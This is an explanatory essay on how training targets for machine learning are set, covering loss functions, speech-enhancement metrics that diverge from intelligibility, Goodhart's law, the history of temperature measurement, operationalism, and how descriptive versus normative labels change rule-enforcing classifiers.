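# Instrument Measurement and Human Judgment as Definitions of Correctness

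## What is a training target, and who or what can set it?

Machine learning programs improve at a task by working through examples instead of following rules written in advance. The training target sets the standard for which outputs are right. It is the value or verdict that the program is given credit for matching. It can come from an instrument or a formula, such as a scanner's full set of measurements or a test that a piece of code passes or fails. It can also come from people, as when a radiologist reads a scan, a listener rates a recording or a user approves of a chatbot's answer. These sources often disagree, and the choice between them affects what the program learns to do.

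### Loss and reward

*Introduction*, the opening chapter of an online deep learning textbook, compares a program's parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, to knobs. The knobs start at random settings. A learning algorithm runs some examples through the program, compares the outputs with the targets, turns the knobs a little to improve the match, and repeats this with more examples. The loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the targets, falls when a turn helps. Gradient descent, the usual method, calculates how a tiny turn of each knob would change the loss, then turns each knob in the direction that reduces the loss.

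For numerical outputs, the most common loss is squared error, and its average over all the outputs is the mean squared error. Suppose software is cleaning up a noisy phone call. A digital recording is a long list of numbers, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. If three of those numbers are 2, 5 and 3 in the clean recording and 1, 5 and 5 in the software's output, the errors are −1, 0 and 2. Their squares are 1, 0 and 4, and the mean of those is 5/3, or about 1.67. If turning a knob lowers the last output from 5 to 4, the squares become 1, 0 and 1, and the loss falls to about 0.67, which is an improvement.

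Squaring makes one big miss count more than several small ones with the same total. An output of 3, 6, 4 is off by 1 everywhere, so its errors add up to 3, just as they do for 1, 5, 5, but its mean squared error is lower, at 1. Whoever picks this formula has decided that big misses matter more, because the recording doesn't determine how to weigh them.

Some tasks have no answer sheet. In reinforcement learning, the program takes actions and receives a reward, where higher is better. Flipping the sign of a loss function turns it into a reward. A chess program might get 1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of the game, and nobody tells it which moves were right. Importantly, a reward can come from someone who could not have produced the right answer. A person who can't write a good essay may still be able to say which of two essays is better, and developers of language models train on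 such judgments.

### Three uses of a score

A score can serve as the training target, as the test of the finished system, or as the definition of success, meaning what people wanted from the system in the first place. These uses are easy to confuse because the same number often appears in all three.

The training target differs from the test because gradient descent works best on a loss that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. Squared error does, but the share of wrong answers doesn't, because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves every answer as it was. So developers train on a substitute. *Addressing the Loss-Metric Mismatch with Adaptive Loss Alignment* (2019) named the resulting problem, which is that the usual losses are not always good approximations of the evaluation metric. A metric is a score that a fixed formula or program computes, with no person involved when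 it runs. The paper proposed adjusting the loss throughout training so that it follows the metric more closely.

*Beyond Surrogates* (Pu, Lian and Chen, 2026) describes a common problem in industry, where a system improves on stored test data but performs no better in live use. Developers hold back some data from training so they can test the system on it, which catches a program that has only memorised its examples. This doesn't protect against a score that measures the wrong thing, because training and testing then share the same mistake.

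The distinction between target and test can also blur unintentionally. *A Comparison of Generative and Discriminative Methods for Speech Enhancement* (2026) describes speech-cleaning programs that learn by minimising a loss such as mean squared error. During training, the researchers saved several versions of each program and kept those that scored best on two metrics, one of them PESQ, a formula that predicts how listeners would rate speech quality. They then evaluated the programs on different data, but with the same two metrics they had used to select the versions.

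Fela and Mowlaee (2026), in *Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse*, give a case where all three uses separate. They tested MetricGAN+, a noise remover whose training target is PESQ, on 2,974 recordings of people making requests to a voice assistant. With noise added, the recordings averaged 1.76 on PESQ, and cleaning raised this to 1.94, so judged by PESQ alone the software worked, though the gain was small. A speech recogniser then transcribed each clip, and a language model sorted the request into one of 77 types. The assigned type differed from the one for the original recording in 13.5% of the noisy clips and 31.8% of the cleaned clips. Measured against the true request types, cleaning turned a right answer wrong in 18.9% of clips and a wrong answer right in 2.5%. After cleaning, the recogniser transcribed "Book me a train ticket" as "We're free to go."

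### The phone call

Suppose someone calls from a busy street and software removes the traffic noise. There are at least three ways to judge whether it worked.

One is fidelity, the closeness of the output to the signal it is meant to represent, which here is the clean waveform, as in the arithmetic above. Engineers can compute fidelity in the laboratory because they record clean speech and add the noise themselves. On a real call, there is no clean version to compare with.

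Another is perceptual quality, which is how good or natural the call sounds to people. The standard summary is the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

One can also check whether the words are preserved. A person or program transcribes what the caller said and counts the mistakes. The word error rate is the number of substituted, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct text. Turning the five-word sentence about the lost train ticket into "We're free to go" takes four substitutions and one deletion, so the error rate is 100%.

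One output can win on one of these counts and lose badly on another. Saijo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge*, report the results of a public competition for speech-cleaning software. Two of the entries, T13 and T1, look like this beside the untouched noisy input:

| | Listeners' rating (MOS) | Closeness to the clean signal (decibels) | Characters a speech recogniser got right |
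|---|---|---|---|
| T13 | 3.69 (1st) | −12.28 (last) | 67.87% |
| T1 | 3.24 (5th) | 12.66 (1st) | 79.80% (1st) |
| Noisy input | 2.13 | 3.24 | 73.41% |

Listeners liked T13 best, but the recogniser did worse on its output than on the noisy input. The table makes this conflict look more general than it is, because the listeners heard only English, while the other columns cover six languages, some of which T13 handled poorly. *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing* (Sach, Fu and colleagues, 2025) later reported results for separate languages. In English, T13's speech sounds matched the clean ones better than the noisy input's did (0.71 against 0.55, where 1 is a perfect match). In Chinese they matched slightly worse (0.56 against 0.59), yet Chinese-speaking listeners still rated T13 second among the thirteen systems compared, so the conflict is real.

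Cleaning a noisy recording can make words harder to recognise for people as well as for speech recognisers. In *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) asked 20 people to write down what they heard. They got 85.6% of the words right from the noisy recordings and between 69.0% and 81.2% after cleaning, depending on which of five programs was used. Computed predictions of sound quality rose for all five programs, but listeners got the fewest words right with the program that scored highest on one of those predictors.

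Audio can score poorly on closeness to the original waveform even when its words are unharmed. Fela and Mowlaee also tested software that removes room echo. Its output was very far from the clean recording by one standard measure, at −23 decibels, but it changed the assistant's reading of the request in only 10.8% of clips, the lowest figure of any condition they tried.

### Fact, perception and norm

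Some of these disagreements arise because people are asking different kinds of question. "Is there a lesion in this scan?" is a question of physical fact. The answer depends on the patient's tissue, so even a unanimous panel of doctors can be wrong. "Does this call sound clear?" is a question about perception, so the answer depends on what people hear. If most listeners hear a muffled voice, a measurement of the waveform might explain why, but it can't show that they don't hear one. "Is this acceptable?" is a question about a norm. Suppose an emergency line wants to use the cleaning software, which occasionally replaces a word with a plausible wrong one. Testing can establish how often this happens, but somebody has to set and defend a standard for how often is too often.

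The kind of question does not determine who or what answers it. Radiologists answer questions of fact, and programs estimate how something will sound. In the phone-call example, the distance from the clean waveform and whether the words survive are matters of fact, while the ratings concern perception. None of the three determines whether anyone should use the software.

Anyone asking a question about perception must also specify whose perception they mean. *Absolute Quality Ratings of Speech Enhancement Systems by Listeners of Different Ages* (Torcoli, Wu et al., 2026) reports ratings from 40 people in their twenties with normal hearing and 67 people aged 60 to 95. Differences between systems that were clear to the younger group were smaller or undetectable for the older group, regardless of how well the older listeners could hear. Developers usually test on young people with good hearing,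 so they may choose a system that has no detectable advantage for the older people who need it most.

### Instruments with people inside them

The categories "instrument" and "human" overlap, as the measurement of light shows. Physicists can measure a lamp's power in watts without any reference to eyes, but the lumen, the unit on a light bulb's box, takes human vision into account. BIPM's *Principles Governing Photometry* (2019), from the international bureau that looks after units of measurement, describes how to calculate lumens by multiplying the power at each wavelength by a curve for the eye's sensitivity at that wavelength and adding up the results. One watt of green light near the peak of the curve comes to 683 lumens, while one watt of infrared comes to practically none because people can't see it. An instrument can take the measurement, but the curve used in the calculation came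 from experiments on human vision.

People also had to agree on the curve. Eyes differ from person to person and respond differently in the dark, so the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) defines standard observers. It uses one curve for daylight levels, another for near-darkness, and blends of the two for levels in between.

Speech metrics have similar origins. ITU (2018), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes its standard metric for phone speech as a way to predict the quality a user would perceive in a listening test. One track of the *ICASSP 2026 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (2026) evaluates programs that predict listeners' ratings, using mean squared error as one measure of accuracy. The formula is the same as in the waveform example, but the targets are now listeners' ratings.

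The clean waveform also depends partly on human judgment. For the 2025 competition, Saijo and colleagues screened part of their training speech with a metric that predicts listeners' ratings, found that much audible noise remained, and picked the clean recordings for one source in the validation set by hand. Counting words also involves choices. de Oliveira and colleagues removed punctuation and expanded "gonna" before they compared texts. When they left the punctuation in, the ranking of the cleaning programs changed in 17 to 19% of resampled data sets for two of their speech recognisers.

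Human judgement is screened and averaged before it reaches the developer. In the listening tests that Sach and colleagues ran, online workers had to pass hearing and equipment checks and answer trap questions, and the organisers discarded unreliable ratings. In the first round, 82.3% of the English ratings passed, compared with only 28.9% of the Japanese. The mean opinion score is an average over the people and answers that passed.

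### Goodhart's law

When people turn a measure into a target, it tends to stop tracking what they adopted it to measure. The two moved together while nobody was trying to change the measure, but trying to change it can make them diverge.

The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark in 1975, about monetary policy. He warned that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once somebody uses it for control, as quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). Keith Hoskin later recast the remark in terms of measures and targets, and Marilyn Strathern popularized that version, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025).

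In the simplest mechanism, a score misleads without any cheating because it equals the true goal plus some random error. Whoever picks the highest scores picks partly for quality and partly for lucky errors, so the winners are on average worse than their scores suggest. Majka and El-Mhamdi calculate that if the goal and the error are independent, both follow bell curves centred on zero, and the goal has three times the variance of the error, then outputs that score above some very high cut-off have an average true value of about three quarters of that cut-off. They call this case benign because pushing the score up still pushes the goal up, although the score becomes worse at ranking the outputs at the very top. They also construct a case where extreme errors are much more common and large errors tend to go with low true values, so raising the score without limit drives the goal to its minimum.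 Which case applies depends on how the errors behave, and in practice developers can usually observe neither the goal nor the error directly.

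## When a person and an instrument disagree, what makes one of them right?

Saying that a score has drifted from its goal assumes that the goal has a value separate from the score. If nobody can observe that value directly, it isn't obvious how anyone could know that the score is off. Physicists had the same problem with temperature. People first judged it by touch, then came to trust instruments that contradicted touch.

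### Why people trust thermometers over touch

Most early thermometers worked because liquids expand as they warm. Reading a temperature from the height of mercury in a tube assumes that mercury expands evenly, so that every degree adds the same length. Testing this assumption means plotting the length against the true temperature and looking for a straight line, which requires another thermometer that somebody already trusts. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, couldn't resolve this circular problem and wrote *Inventing Temperature* (2004) to find out how scientists had solved it. He explains in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'* that theory couldn't solve it, because physicists needed trustworthy thermometers to work out the theory of heat.

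The liquid in a thermometer affects its reading. Suppose someone marks 0 and 100 on mercury, alcohol and water thermometers, using freezing and boiling water, and divides each tube evenly in between. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26, according to NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lecture notes, which reproduce figures from the book.

Jean-André De Luc, an eighteenth-century Genevan naturalist, tested thermometers by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. He expected the mixture to be halfway between the two temperatures, which was 40 on his scale, where water boiled at 80. His mercury thermometer read 38.6 and his alcohol one 33.7, so he favoured mercury. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming at every temperature. The chemist John Dalton objected in 1808 that mixing was of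 little use until somebody had established this, and establishing it requires a thermometer.

People first judged temperature by touch. The first devices were thermoscopes, tubes of liquid with no numbers on them, and people trusted them because the liquid rose when things felt warmer and fell when they felt colder. Later the devices sometimes contradicted those same sensations. Chang uses an old experiment to explain why scientists then trusted the device over touch. A person holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold for a while, then puts both in the same bucket of lukewarm water. The water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, while a thermoscope gives one reading.

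This argument assumes that the water in the bucket has only one temperature, which no experiment establishes. Chang calls this the principle of single value, meaning that a real physical property can't have two values at once in the same situation. He thinks people can't accept anything that violates the principle as real, though he grants that the principle could be false. Without it, one could say that the water is both warm and cold, and there would be no disagreement to settle.

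The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault applied the same principle to instruments. In results from 1847, he compared thermometers of the same type that differed in some detail. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Thermometers filled with air at different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340°C, so Regnault chose air for high temperatures. He needed almost no theory of heat to do this. He still used mercury thermometers inside his apparatus for a small correction, where their errors hardly mattered.

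A type of thermometer could give perfectly consistent readings and still be wrong. If two types had each passed Regnault's consistency test but disagreed with each other, he could not have used the test to choose between them.

Chang calls the larger pattern epistemic iteration. Researchers adopt a standard that they know is shaky, use it to learn more about the world, and then use that knowledge to correct the standard. *Sensory Measurements*, by Barwich and Chang, traces this pattern through the history of heat. Eighteenth-century physicists trusted mercury thermometers without full justification. Their measurements, along with some new theory, led their successors to prefer gas thermometers and use them to correct the mercury ones. Research on gases contributed to thermodynamics, which William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used to define absolute temperature around 1850. Gas thermometers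 were only approximately right by his definition.

This process can also lead scientists to reject a standard. Josiah Wedgwood, the porcelain maker, measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank in them, and the Royal Society elected him a fellow partly for this. Others timed how long a hot object took to cool, or weighed the ice it melted. Several of these methods agreed reasonably well with each other but poorly with Wedgwood's, so scientists dropped his.

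Instruments can be badly wrong at temperatures people can't judge by touch either. Johann Gmelin, who explored Siberia between 1733 and 1743, recorded a temperature of −120°F, or about −84°C. The NYU notes quote him as trusting the figure because his thermometer was "not subject to the same deception as the senses". But his mercury had frozen, and mercury shrinks when it freezes, so the reading was too low. The physicist Claude Pouillet later put mercury's freezing point at about −40°C, after an air thermometer, an electrical one and several alcohol ones all gave similar answers. The case for −40°C was that instruments with different weaknesses agreed. Granados Mateo points out in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that none of them was a secure foundation on its own.

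People came to trust the thermometer over the skin because of its record, without having to assume that devices are better than people in general. Doctors took longer to accept the thermometer. *38°C* (Gänger, 2025) quotes an 1870 Brazilian medical textbook which taught that feeling a patient's skin was no longer enough, because the physician might be deceived.

### Defining the quantity by the procedure

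A quicker way out of the circle is to define temperature as whatever a mercury thermometer reads, so that a mercury thermometer's reading can't be wrong.

The physicist Percy Bridgman came close to this view for practical reasons. At Harvard, he produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and all the existing gauges broke, so he had to invent new ways to measure the pressures he reached. He was also impressed by Einstein's point that "at the same time" has no fixed meaning for distant events until someone specifies how to check it. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman wrote that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", meaning the steps used to measure it. This view became known as operationalism.

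Bridgman accepted the odd consequences of defining a concept by how it is measured. People measure the distance to a goal post with a ruler, but they need light and a long chain of reasoning to measure the distance to a star. He thought these were, strictly, two concepts that share the name "length", and that the shared name is acceptable only if the procedures give the same numbers wherever both can be used. By the same reasoning, mercury temperature and air temperature are different quantities, so Regnault's thermometers were not giving conflicting measurements of one quantity.

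The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), also by Chang, collects the objections. The most damaging is that operationalism makes it pointless to ask whether a measurement is valid. If the quality of a phone call were by definition its PESQ score, then the noise remover that raised PESQ while garbling people's requests to a voice assistant would have improved the calls, however many requests it garbled. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that concepts would multiply without end and that scientists would lose the simple, unified account of nature they were aiming for. The physicist Henry Margenau argued that operationalism is trivial if mental and pencil-and-paper work count as operations, and too restrictive if only laboratory procedures count. Bridgman later admitted that his famous sentence was "obviously going too far when taken out of context".

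Psychologists found some use for a milder version. Edward Tolman, who studied rats, defined hunger in his experiments as the time since an animal last ate. He needed something he could control, and he didn't claim that hunger was nothing more than that. A definition of this kind can be revised if it tracks hunger badly. Bridgman's warning against stretching a concept beyond the range where its procedure works has also held up well, and Gmelin's frozen thermometer shows why.

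### Properties that depend on people

Human sensation was a rough first guide to temperature, which doesn't depend on human beings. For other properties, human responses may be part of the definition. Philosophers traditionally distinguish primary qualities from secondary qualities. Objects have primary qualities, such as shape and weight, whether or not anyone perceives them. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secondary qualities* (1998) defines secondary qualities as properties that "incorporate sensory responses in their conditions of application". Colour is the usual example, although philosophers dispute which properties are secondary.

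In 1989 the philosopher Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" for concepts like red. On this view, as *Response-Dependence Theories* explains, something is red if and only if it would look red under normal conditions, and anyone who understands the word can know this without experiments. Shape is different. A square table looks square to most people in good light, but that is a discovery about eyesight. If everybody woke up tomorrow seeing square tables as oblong, they would all be wrong about the tables. It's much less clear that everybody could be permanently wrong about which things are red.

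Another philosopher, Crispin Wright, developed the stronger claim that the judgments of a suitable person determine the facts about such qualities, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* describes. The claim then depends on who counts as suitable and which conditions count as normal. If these are defined as whatever it takes for people to get colours right, the claim is true but uninformative, since the same definition would make it true of squares. A specific definition, such as daylight at noon and eyes like those of most people, makes the claim informative, but it no longer follows from the meaning of "red", and somebody has to explain why noon and why the majority. The listening tests in which younger and older adults disagreed raise the same difficulty, since neither group misheard. Which group should define "sounds better" depends on who will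 use the system.

Even a precise formula can give the wrong answer. Suppose a green chameleon sits in a dark box and turns red whenever light falls on it. It would look red under normal viewing conditions, but it is green now. Philosophers call this the chameleon problem, and it arises whenever setting up the conditions for a judgment changes the thing being judged.

The people who set standards for lighting couldn't wait for philosophers to agree, which is why the lumen rests on a standard observer. For light of a single wavelength, the conversion is

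lumens = 683 × V × watts

where V is the standard eye's sensitivity at that wavelength, on a scale where the peak is 1. At 555 nanometres, which is green, V is 1, so one watt gives 683 lumens. At 650 nanometres, which is red, V is about 0.107, so one watt gives about 73 lumens. A lamp that emits half a watt at each of these wavelengths gives about 342 + 37, or 378 lumens after rounding.

A power meter would give the same reading for the watt of green light and the watt of red. That reading would be correct, and so would someone who said the green light was far brighter, because the meter measures power and the person is describing brightness. Switching to the standard curve for near-darkness leaves the green watt at 683 lumens but lowers the red one to just over 1. The ratio between them rises from about 9 to 1 to roughly 600 to 1, although the lamps haven't changed.

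Vision researchers have known since the 1950s that the daylight curve, which dates from 1924, puts the eye's sensitivity to violet and deep blue light too low. The international lighting commission published a corrected curve in 1990 but kept the old one for official measurements, so that figures from different decades would stay comparable. People with ordinary eyesight might therefore find a deep blue lamp brighter than its lumens suggest. The meter's reading in lumens is still correct, because the 1924 curve is part of the lumen's definition, but the people are right about how bright the lamp looks. The measure began as a summary of human responses and has become a defined quantity in its own right, which broadly fits Bridgman's view.

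*An Instrument which Tells us what the Body Feels*, a conference paper from July 2026, describes the kata-thermometer, which the London physiologist Leonard Hill invented to measure comfort. It combined a dry thermometer with a wet one, because people lose heat by evaporation as well as to the surrounding air. If the people in a room feel chilly when the kata-thermometer indicates they should be comfortable, the instrument has failed to measure comfort, even if both its thermometers are accurate.

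### Measuring what people can tell apart

Some researchers have tried to measure sensation. Their basic tool is the just noticeable difference, the smallest change that a person can reliably detect. An experimenter might hand someone two weights, ask which is heavier, and count a difference as noticeable if the person gets it right three times out of four.

In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber found that the just noticeable difference grows roughly in proportion to the starting amount. A person who can just notice 2 grams added to 100 will need about 4 grams added to 200. Gustav Fechner turned this into a scale in 1860 by assuming that every just noticeable difference feels like a step of the same size. In the example, each step multiplies the weight by 1.02, so going from 100 to 200 grams takes log 2 ÷ log 1.02, or about 35 steps. Going from 200 to 400 grams takes another 35. Under Fechner's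 assumption, each doubling adds the same amount of sensation, so sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus.

Nobody could check the assumption of equal steps without a separate way to measure sensation. Barwich and Chang point out that this is the same circle as with the thermometer. The psychologist S. S. Stevens later dismissed Fechner's law as "erroneous" and complained that its influence had crowded out better ideas. Luchetti (2024), in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*, adds that Fechner had to assume that people share the same basic physiology, but still regards the law as a successful first step in a longer process.

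Barwich and Chang believe that iteration can solve these problems for the senses as it did for heat. They quote Eran Tal, a philosopher of measurement, who doubts whether it can do so for questionnaires on well-being. Luchetti's paper suggests a reason for the doubt. An experimenter and a subject can both look at a weight, but only one person can perceive a mood. Pouillet could measure the same mercury with several instruments, but researchers who study well-being have no comparable shared object. Tal's doubt seems reasonable for moods but much less so for loudness or smell.

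Experiments on just noticeable differences also involve two questions that are easy to confuse. One is which weight is heavier, which a balance can settle even when the person holding the weights gets it wrong. The other is whether that person can tell the weights apart, which only their performance can settle. Their own opinion isn't decisive, since someone may insist that they're guessing and still be right far more often than chance would predict. Pauen (2023), in *Mental measurement and the introspective privilege*, argues that outside methods can prevail over people's reports of their own experience. In smell tests, for example, some patients fail to report an odour, yet their sniffing changes when researchers expose them to something foul. Barwich and Chang describe how doctors can use this response to help rule out loss of smell as the explanation for the failure to report.

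### When neither side is the standard

Psychologists often have no equivalent of the balance. For a long time they validated a test by comparing it with a criterion, such as a doctor's diagnosis, and treated the criterion as correct. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argue that this is often arbitrary. They imagine a tester who looks for "compulsive rigidity" by noting whether people count the dots in a drawing, then compares the results with psychiatrists' ratings. One patient doesn't count dots and seems easygoing, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid, partly because he straightened a crooked blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so there's no reason to let the psychiatrist's rating define rigidity.

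Their alternative is to treat rigidity as a construct, an attribute that researchers postulate to explain what people do, and to treat both the test and the psychiatrist as fallible evidence about it. Researchers work out what the construct should and shouldn't correlate with, then check as many of those predictions as they can. Cronbach and Meehl give an invented example of a test that is supposed to measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). That result could also mean that the test measures academic ambition. But the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), and hardly at all with social class or career plans, which is not the pattern ambition would predict. No single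 comparison is decisive, so the case for the test depends on how well the results fit together.

Cronbach and Meehl also tell the story of touch and the thermometer, half a century before Chang's book, and claim intelligence tests followed the same path. Early IQ tests gained acceptance because their scores tended to match teachers' opinions. By 1955, if a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, Cronbach and Meehl would believe the score and look for what had misled the teachers.

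Comparing the IQ test to the thermometer makes the test look better supported than it is. For the thermometer, Barwich and Chang can list the agreement between observers, the more regular laws that emerged, such as steady melting points, and finally a theory of moving particles that explained why mercury expands. They have no comparable theory for IQ. They see nothing wrong with combining mental tests whose results correlate, but they call identifying the result as *the* measure of intelligence "highly problematic".

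Two tests can also conflict because the trait they are meant to measure is really several traits. Doctors in North America mostly use a scratch-and-sniff kit that gives one overall score for smell. Doctors in central Europe prefer a kit that separately tests how faint an odour a person can detect, whether they can tell odours apart and whether they can name them. Patients who had part of their brain surgically removed were worse at naming odours but no worse at detecting faint ones. The two kits could therefore disagree about such a patient without either being faulty, because the sense of smell involves more than one ability.

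### Keeping people out of the picture

People sometimes prefer an instrument simply because no person is involved. *The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) traces this preference through scientific atlases, the picture books from which scientists learn what a normal skull or a typical cloud looks like. Eighteenth-century atlas makers were proud to use their judgment. They would not have thought to draw one particular sun-scorched, caterpillar-chewed clover, to use an example from *Algorists Dream of Objectivity*. They wanted to show the typical clover, and deciding what was typical took experience.

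In the later nineteenth century, many scientists came to see such choices as a temptation to resist. Daston and Galison call the new ideal mechanical objectivity. Its watchword was "let nature speak for itself", and its tools were cameras and self-recording devices, which aren't affected by fatigue or attachment to a theory. Early photographs were often less lifelike than paintings, if only because they lacked colour, but scientists valued them because the camera seemed to remove human choice. Removing human choice guards against one source of error without making the result accurate.

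It also made atlases harder to use. A photograph of one patient's liver records everything about that liver, including whatever is peculiar to it, and a student can't tell from the picture which features matter. Twentieth-century scientists turned to what Daston and Galison, in their 2007 book *Objectivity*, call trained judgment. Frederic and Erna Gibbs, for instance, published an atlas of brain-wave recordings in 1941 to train readers' eyes until they could diagnose at a glance. Unlike the eighteenth-century naturalist's gift for seeing ideal forms, this was a skill that ordinary professionals could learn.

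The two ideals guard against different mistakes. A fixed procedure protects against wishful thinking, and an expert may notice when the procedure doesn't suit the case. Metrics fit to radiologists' ratings combine the two ideals, since a program applies the radiologists' judgment mechanically, including to images they have never seen.

### Evidence, or part of the property?

These cases suggest a test for any disagreement between people and an instrument. The test is whether all suitable judges, in good conditions and with plenty of time, could agree on an answer that differs from the instrument's and still be wrong. If they could, their judgment is evidence of the property. This is true of the lukewarm bucket, which would have the same temperature even if everybody's hands had come out of hot water. If they couldn't all be wrong, their judgment is part of what the property is, as with whether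 a room feels comfortable to the people in it.

When human judgment is only evidence of a property, a disagreement should be judged by how accurate the person and the instrument have each been on cases where the answer later became clear, and by whether other methods with different weaknesses support either one. Sometimes an experienced person will have the better record. When human judgment is part of what defines the property, the instrument only predicts that judgment, and a persistent mismatch counts against the instrument. Individual people can still be mistaken. If a listener with broken headphones calls a recording muffled, his rating can be discounted because he didn't hear the recording properly.

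The test applies to a specific question, and the same word can be used to ask several. "Is it cold in here?" may be about the air temperature or about how people feel, and people have the final say only about how they feel. The test is harder to apply to questions about what is acceptable, because even a unanimous panel can apply a bad rule.

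## Can a rule or a value be labelled as if it were a fact?

Most questions about what is acceptable contain questions of fact. A school that bans short skirts has to know how short a skirt is before it can decide whether a pupil broke the rule. One way to train a program to enforce the rule, then, is to ask people whether the skirts in photos look short and have a computer apply the ban. This works only if people asked whether a skirt looks short would give the same answers as people asked whether it breaks the rule.

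### Descriptive and normative labels

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this with four invented codes. They covered clothing in an office or school, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments on an online forum. Each code listed three features, any one of which was enough for a violation. For example, a meal violated the code if it was high in sugar, contained a significant amount of fried food or had less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables.

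The researchers gathered 2,000 photos or comments for each code and recruited 3,373 people online in the United States and Canada. Some gave descriptive, or factual, labels by saying whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a yes on any feature as a violation. Others gave normative labels by reading the rule, saying whether the item broke it, and then marking the features that justified their answer. Every item got 20 labels of each kind.

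Descriptive labels led to harsher verdicts for all four codes. On average, the share of people whose answers amounted to a violation was higher by less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference was statistically significant for 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of individual meals, and for 63.3% of the meals that the descriptive labellers disagreed about. These gaps are probably larger than they would be in everyday use, because the researchers picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present.

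The dress code banned high skin exposure, any text or graphics, and short shorts or skirts. Suppose a photo shows a woman in a sleeveless blouse with a small printed logo and a skirt that ends just above the knee. Someone only describing the photo might reasonably say that all three banned features are present, since her arms and lower legs are bare, the logo is a graphic and the skirt is on the short side. The computer then records a violation. Someone with the dress code in front of them could notice the same details but still see ordinary office wear, and may answer that the outfit doesn't break the code because they take it to be aimed at beachwear and slogans.

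Combining the features can add to the harshness. If each of three features on a borderline photo has a 30% chance of getting a yes, and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one yes, and therefore a violation, is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But this can't explain the whole gap, because the normative labellers also marked 11 of the 12 individual features less often than the descriptive labellers did.

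Missing context doesn't explain the difference either. "Short" may mean one thing at a party and another at work, so the researchers asked another group to describe the clothes while considering whether they "could be worn in an office or school setting", and gave similar hints for the other codes. The computed verdicts still differed significantly from the normative ones. Whether people gave their verdict before or after marking the features also made no significant difference.

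### What models learned from each kind of label

Balagopalan and her co-authors then trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them all against normative labels for items they had held back. The models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate for all four codes and more often flagged items that people had found acceptable. Training on descriptive labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. For the comments, switching to a larger model raised accuracy by 2.1%, while training the small model on normative labels raised it by 5.5%, although the comment results varied a lot between training runs.

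Developers already use factual labels to enforce rules. Balagopalan and colleagues found examples in systems that check clothing on construction sites and in systems that monitor online exams, and they suspect the practice is standard.

"Accuracy" in these results means agreement with the people who judged violations. A school that thought those people were too lenient could take the same numbers as evidence that the descriptive model applied its rules more faithfully. Whether the model made errors therefore depends on why the two groups differed. In *Study*, Zewe quotes Balagopalan telling MIT News that the team "didn't explicitly test why this happens".

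### Are the normative labellers too lenient?

People sometimes deny that a rule was broken when it plainly was. In *Excuse Validation*, Turri and Blouw had people read about a chess player who takes 45 seconds to move a rook when the rule allows 30, but who has good reason to think he is following the rule. Of the readers who correctly stated both numbers, only 41% agreed that the move was incorrect in any sense. In a second experiment, which used five such stories and asked directly whether the person broke the rules, 56% said yes. When the researchers removed the detailed excuse, only 2 of 95 people denied that the player broke the rules. Almost everybody accepted the description "unintentionally broke the rules" when it was available, which suggests that those who denied the violation did so to avoid blaming someone blameless.

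Readers who said the chess player hadn't broken the rule were wrong about the rule as written, since 45 is more than 30. But excuses can't explain much of the gap that Balagopalan and her co-authors measured, because their photos came with none. Two of the largest gaps were for photos of plates of food and of dogs.

They suggest that their participants were giving the benefit of the doubt. A mistaken description does little harm, while a mistaken finding of a violation can hurt someone. A person who is 60% sure that a dog is large might call it large when describing a photo, yet want to be 80% sure before ruling that it can't live in the building. This is lenient but consistent. Criminal courts also require more certainty to convict than people need for everyday beliefs.

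Another explanation is that applying a rule includes deciding what it is for and where it shouldn't apply. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, gave 115 people cases in which a rule's wording conflicted with its purpose. For example, a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. A blind man's well-trained guide dog violates only the wording, while a naughty pet monkey violates only the purpose. Both wording and purpose affected whether people thought someone had broken the rule. Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, found that people can hold someone culpable who hasn't broken the letter of the law. Leniency can't explain that, because a lenient judge would have no reason to blame someone who kept to the wording.

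Normative labellers seem to have given the benefit of the doubt more than they made exceptions to the rule. Someone who makes an exception for a guide dog still agrees that it is a dog, but the normative labellers were less likely than the descriptive labellers to agree that the features were present. This evidence is ambiguous, because the form asked normative labellers to mark features as reasons for their verdict, and those who found no violation may have felt they had nothing to mark.

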